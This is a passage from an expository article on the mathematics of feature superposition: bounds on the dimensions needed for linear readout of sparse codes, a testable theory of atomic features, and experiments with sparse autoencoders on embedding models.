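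$$\langle b_i, Ax \rangle = x_i \langle b_i, a_i \rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j \langle b_i, a_j \rangle,$$

and the sum on the right is interference from the other active features. Garg and colleagues require the error to be below some tolerance $\eta$ for every feature and every $k$-sparse $x$ with entries between $-1$ and $1$.

When $\eta \le 1/2$, this condition implies uniform uniqueness. Suppose a nonzero null vector had at most $2k$ nonzero entries. We could scale it so that its largest entry is $\pm 1$ and write it as the difference of two $k$-sparse codes, which would produce the same activation. The readout would give both codes the same value for the feature with the largest entry, but the codes differ by 1 there, so the readout would miss one of them by at least $1/2$. Accurate linear readout therefore requires a spark greater than $2k$. The converse fails, and linear readout can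 require more dimensions than uniqueness does.

For an upper bound, Garg and colleagues set each probe equal to its feature's direction. If the columns have length 1 and all cosines between different columns are below $\eta/k$ in absolute value, then $k$ active features contribute at most $k \cdot \eta/k = \eta$ of interference. Random columns with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ can meet this condition. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random signs is likely to be from zero, bounds the probability that a given pair has a cosine above $\mu$ in absolute value by $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Summing this bound over all pairs shows that some choice of signs works when $d > 4\ln n / \mu^2$. With $\mu = \eta/k$, this threshold is of order $k^2 \log n$ for fixed $\eta$, so for fixed $k$ the number of linearly accessible features can still be exponential in $d$.

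The lower bound has to cover every choice of directions and probes, so it can't rely on cosines between feature directions. It instead uses the $n \times n$ matrix $C = B^\top A$, where the columns of $B$ are the probes and $C_{ij}$ is the response of probe $i$ to feature $j$. The matrix $C$ has rank at most $d$, and its diagonal entries must be within $\eta$ of 1.

1. A theorem of Noga Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. For an $r \times r$ matrix with off-diagonal entries below $\theta$, the rank is at least of order $\log r / (\theta^2 \log(1/\theta))$.
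2. Let $r = n/(4k+1)$. If $d$ is too small for $\theta$ of about $\eta/k$, then among any $r$ features some pair must interfere by more than $\eta/k$.
3. Draw a graph that links every interfering pair. It has no set of $r$ vertices without a link, so by Turán's theorem it has at least $n^2/2r - n/2$ links.
4. Each link gives a large entry of $C$, so by averaging over the $n$ rows, some row has at least $2k$ of them. At least $k$ of these have the same sign.
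5. Switching on those $k$ features at full strength, with feature $i$ absent, produces interference above $\eta$. This contradicts the required accuracy.

So $d$ must be at least of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$. The theorem assumes that $\eta > \sqrt5\, k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, which the paper describes as inconsequential because it focuses mainly on very small $k$. For $k = 50$ and $n = 10^6$, however, this requires $\eta > 0.79$, so the theorem does not cover any useful accuracy.

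A further theorem fills this gap for features that are either on or off. It requires only a threshold $t_i$ that the inner product exceeds exactly when feature $i$ is active. The same graph argument gives a bound of the same order on the number of dimensions, because $k$ other features can together raise the inner product above the threshold when feature $i$ is inactive, or lower it below the threshold when feature $i$ is active. A linear readout with error below $1/2$ can use $1/2$ as its threshold, so the bound applies there too. Garg and colleagues state the bound for $k < \sqrt n$, but the printed proof requires roughly $k^2(4k + 1) < n$, which holds for $k = 50$ and $n = 10^6$.

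The threshold version also covers real neurons that add a bias and apply a monotonic activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Testing the output of such a neuron amounts to comparing the inner product with a threshold, so the bias and activation function can't reduce the order of the number of dimensions required. The result does not cover decoders with two layers or several rounds of correction.

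Low coherence is sufficient for linear readout, but Garg and colleagues show that it isn't necessary. They start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n, a^*, b^*$ and set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

For $\lambda = 3$, the cosine between any two feature directions is about 0.9, and each feature's direction is nearly orthogonal to its own probe, with a cosine of about 0.1. The readout still works, because $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle$ is close to 1 and $\langle b_i, a_j \rangle$ is close to 0, but the proof requires up to $(1 + \lambda)^4 = 256$ times as many dimensions. Such arrangements need long vectors, because if all directions and probes have length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different directions must be nearly orthogonal.

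### Most inputs instead of all inputs

The factor $k^2$ comes from inputs whose active features all interfere in the same direction. With a random dictionary, this rarely happens on a given input. Each cosine has size about $1/\sqrt d$ and a random sign, so $k$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$, rather than the worst case of closer to $k/\sqrt d$.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. Fix a support of size $k$, then draw the columns uniformly from the unit sphere and the coefficients from any distribution on $[-1, 1]$ that is independent of the columns. Without noise, using each column as its own probe keeps all $n$ errors below $\eta$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

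$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\eta^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

This grows like $k \log n$ instead of $k^2 \log n$. Noise is allowed too, but the amount allowed per coordinate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

The guarantee is compatible with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues because Vompa fixes the support before drawing the dictionary, while the lower bound uses the opposite order. On average over dictionaries, at most a share $\delta$ of inputs fail, but any particular dictionary can fail on some inputs. Independence is a strong assumption for a trained network, whose directions depend on which features tend to occur together.

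| Requirement | Order of $d$ | $k = 50$, $n = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact uniqueness | $2k$ | 100 |
| Stable or ℓ1 decoding of every $k$-sparse code | $k \ln(n/k)$ | 495 |
| Linear readout of most inputs, random dictionary | $k \ln n$ | 691 |
| Linear readout of every input, lower bound | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(n/k)$ | 6,329 |
| Linear readout of every input, upper bound | $k^2 \ln n$ | 34,539 |

Only the 100 in the top row is an actual number of dimensions. The others leave out constants, so they don't show that a network with 6,000 dimensions has too few. The constants matter a great deal. At $\eta = 1/2$, the construction of Garg and colleagues takes about 553,000 dimensions for a million features, a reduction of less than half from one dimension per feature. Vompa's formula, with a failure probability of 1 per cent, gives about 7,600. The growth with $k$ is more informative than the numbers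 themselves. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions required for ℓ1 decoding, but nearly quadruples those required for linear readout of every input.

Vompa also applies the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sparse combinations of learned directions. The decoder's weights form the dictionary, and a standard encoder computes one inner product per feature, adds a bias, and applies an activation function or keeps only the $k$ largest values. Vompa places such encoders in the linear regime. This goes slightly beyond the theorem for encoders that keep the $k$ largest values, because they compare features with each other and the theorem treats each feature separately.

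To test whether several rounds of decoding help, Vompa replaced the activations in one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from different autoencoders. A one-step encoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution, raised it by 0.041 with 32 steps. But another iterative method raised it by 0.132 with 16 steps, so more computation didn't always help. The experiment measured how well the model worked with the reconstructions, not whether the autoencoders found the right features. Vompa calls the connection between the theory and the workings of language models speculative.

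### The margin as a hypothesis about language models

All these results assume a dictionary with a margin. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) postulates that language models have one. It assumes that there are $n$ unit directions with some margin $\gamma$ on $2k$-sparse vectors, and that every input's representation is exactly $Ax$ for a nonnegative $k$-sparse code $x$. It calls the features of this dictionary atomic.

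To rule out other dictionaries that describe the same representations equally well, Peng and colleagues assume richness, which means that for every set of $k$ features, the codes that inputs produce on that set are too varied to fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. Under this assumption, no exact dictionary with a margin of its own has a smaller $k$, and any such dictionary with the same $n$ and $k$ is the same dictionary apart from the order of its features. An exact dictionary with fewer than $n$ features must use at least $2k$ of them on some input.

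They illustrate this with vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might coin one word for the pair to save space in the dictionary. To describe a tree alone, that person would then need the combined word and another meaning "no sidewalk".

The proof begins like the one for generic uniqueness. Let $B$ be a competing dictionary with $n'$ columns and at most $k'$ active features per input. Richness implies that the span of any $k$ columns of $A$ lies inside the span of some $k'$ columns of $B$. Suppose $k' \le 2k - 1$. Each $a_i$ has a unique $k'$-sparse code over $B$, so we can link feature $i$ to the columns of $B$ in that code.

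Any set of up to $2k$ features is linked to at least as many columns of $B$, because the corresponding columns of $A$ are independent. Any set of up to $k$ features is linked to at most $2k - 1$ columns, because their span lies inside the span of $k'$ columns. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that a set of features of any size is linked to at least as many columns of $B$. Hall's marriage theorem then assigns each feature its own column, so $n' \ge n$.

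This argument uses the two margins only to ensure that $\mathrm{spark}(A) > 2k$ and $\mathrm{spark}(B) > 2k'$, so for exact representations the theorem is a result about the spark. AI systems produced the final proofs. The authors reviewed them and provide formal verifications in the proof assistant Lean.

For almost every choice of unit directions, the penalty for a smaller dictionary can be much larger than a factor of two. A dictionary with $n' > d$ features then needs

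$$k' \ge 1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{n - n'}{n}.$$

In 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the features forces some input to use at least 309.

Richness is a demanding assumption. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited input length has finitely many inputs, and for $k \ge 2$ finitely many codes always fit into finitely many lines. Richness can hold only as an idealisation. It also fails if one feature never occurs without another. If "red square" is active only when "red" is, then on any set of $k$ features that contains "red square" but not "red", its strength is always zero. The directions themselves are then ambiguous, since

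$$x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 = (x_1 + \lambda x_2)\, a_1 + x_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1),$$

where $a_1$ stands for "red" and $a_2$ for "red square". Both sides activate the same two features on the same inputs, but with different directions for "red square". Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such hierarchies, which recovers when each feature is active but not its direction.

### Tests on sparse autoencoders

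A trained autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately and may have far fewer features than the model, so the exact theorem doesn't apply to it. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Under regularity assumptions on the data, a nearly optimal dictionary with $m$ features recovers every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

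They tested this on gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on embeddings of 90 million texts, allowing 32 active features at the smaller sizes and up to 128 at the largest. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent for the Nemotron model had a match at all five larger sizes. Comparing features by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

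Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components compared in the same way shared at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent, so similarity between the collections is unlikely to explain all of the autoencoders' overlap.

Earlier researchers had found that broad features split into narrower ones as autoencoders grow. Under the theory, a broad feature lost in this way should return at larger sizes. Some did, including one for words that begin with "a". But the effect disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active features as the largest ones, so the splitting may come mainly from setting $k$ too low.

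These results are evidence that many learned features are stable across sizes and training data, which weakens the view that autoencoders only divide the data more finely as they grow. The results are consistent with the postulate, but they have another possible explanation. The autoencoders share an architecture and a training objective, which could favour the same directions even if no exact sparse code exists. The 70 per cent figure also goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls like $1/i^2$, the guarantee for 4,096 features covers only about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ of them, up to a constant. The largest Gemini autoencoder also contains 114,762 pairs of features classified as parent and child, and richness fails wherever the child never occurs without its parent.

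The tests also don't measure the spark or the margin of either model's features. At $k = 128$, the postulate requires that no combination of 256 directions nearly cancels, and matching one direction at a time gives no information about whether this holds. Coherence couldn't establish it either, because for 131,072 directions in 3,072 dimensions, even the lowest possible coherence would certify a margin only up to $k = 28$. Peng and colleagues also leave for later work the residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer of a language model reads and updates.
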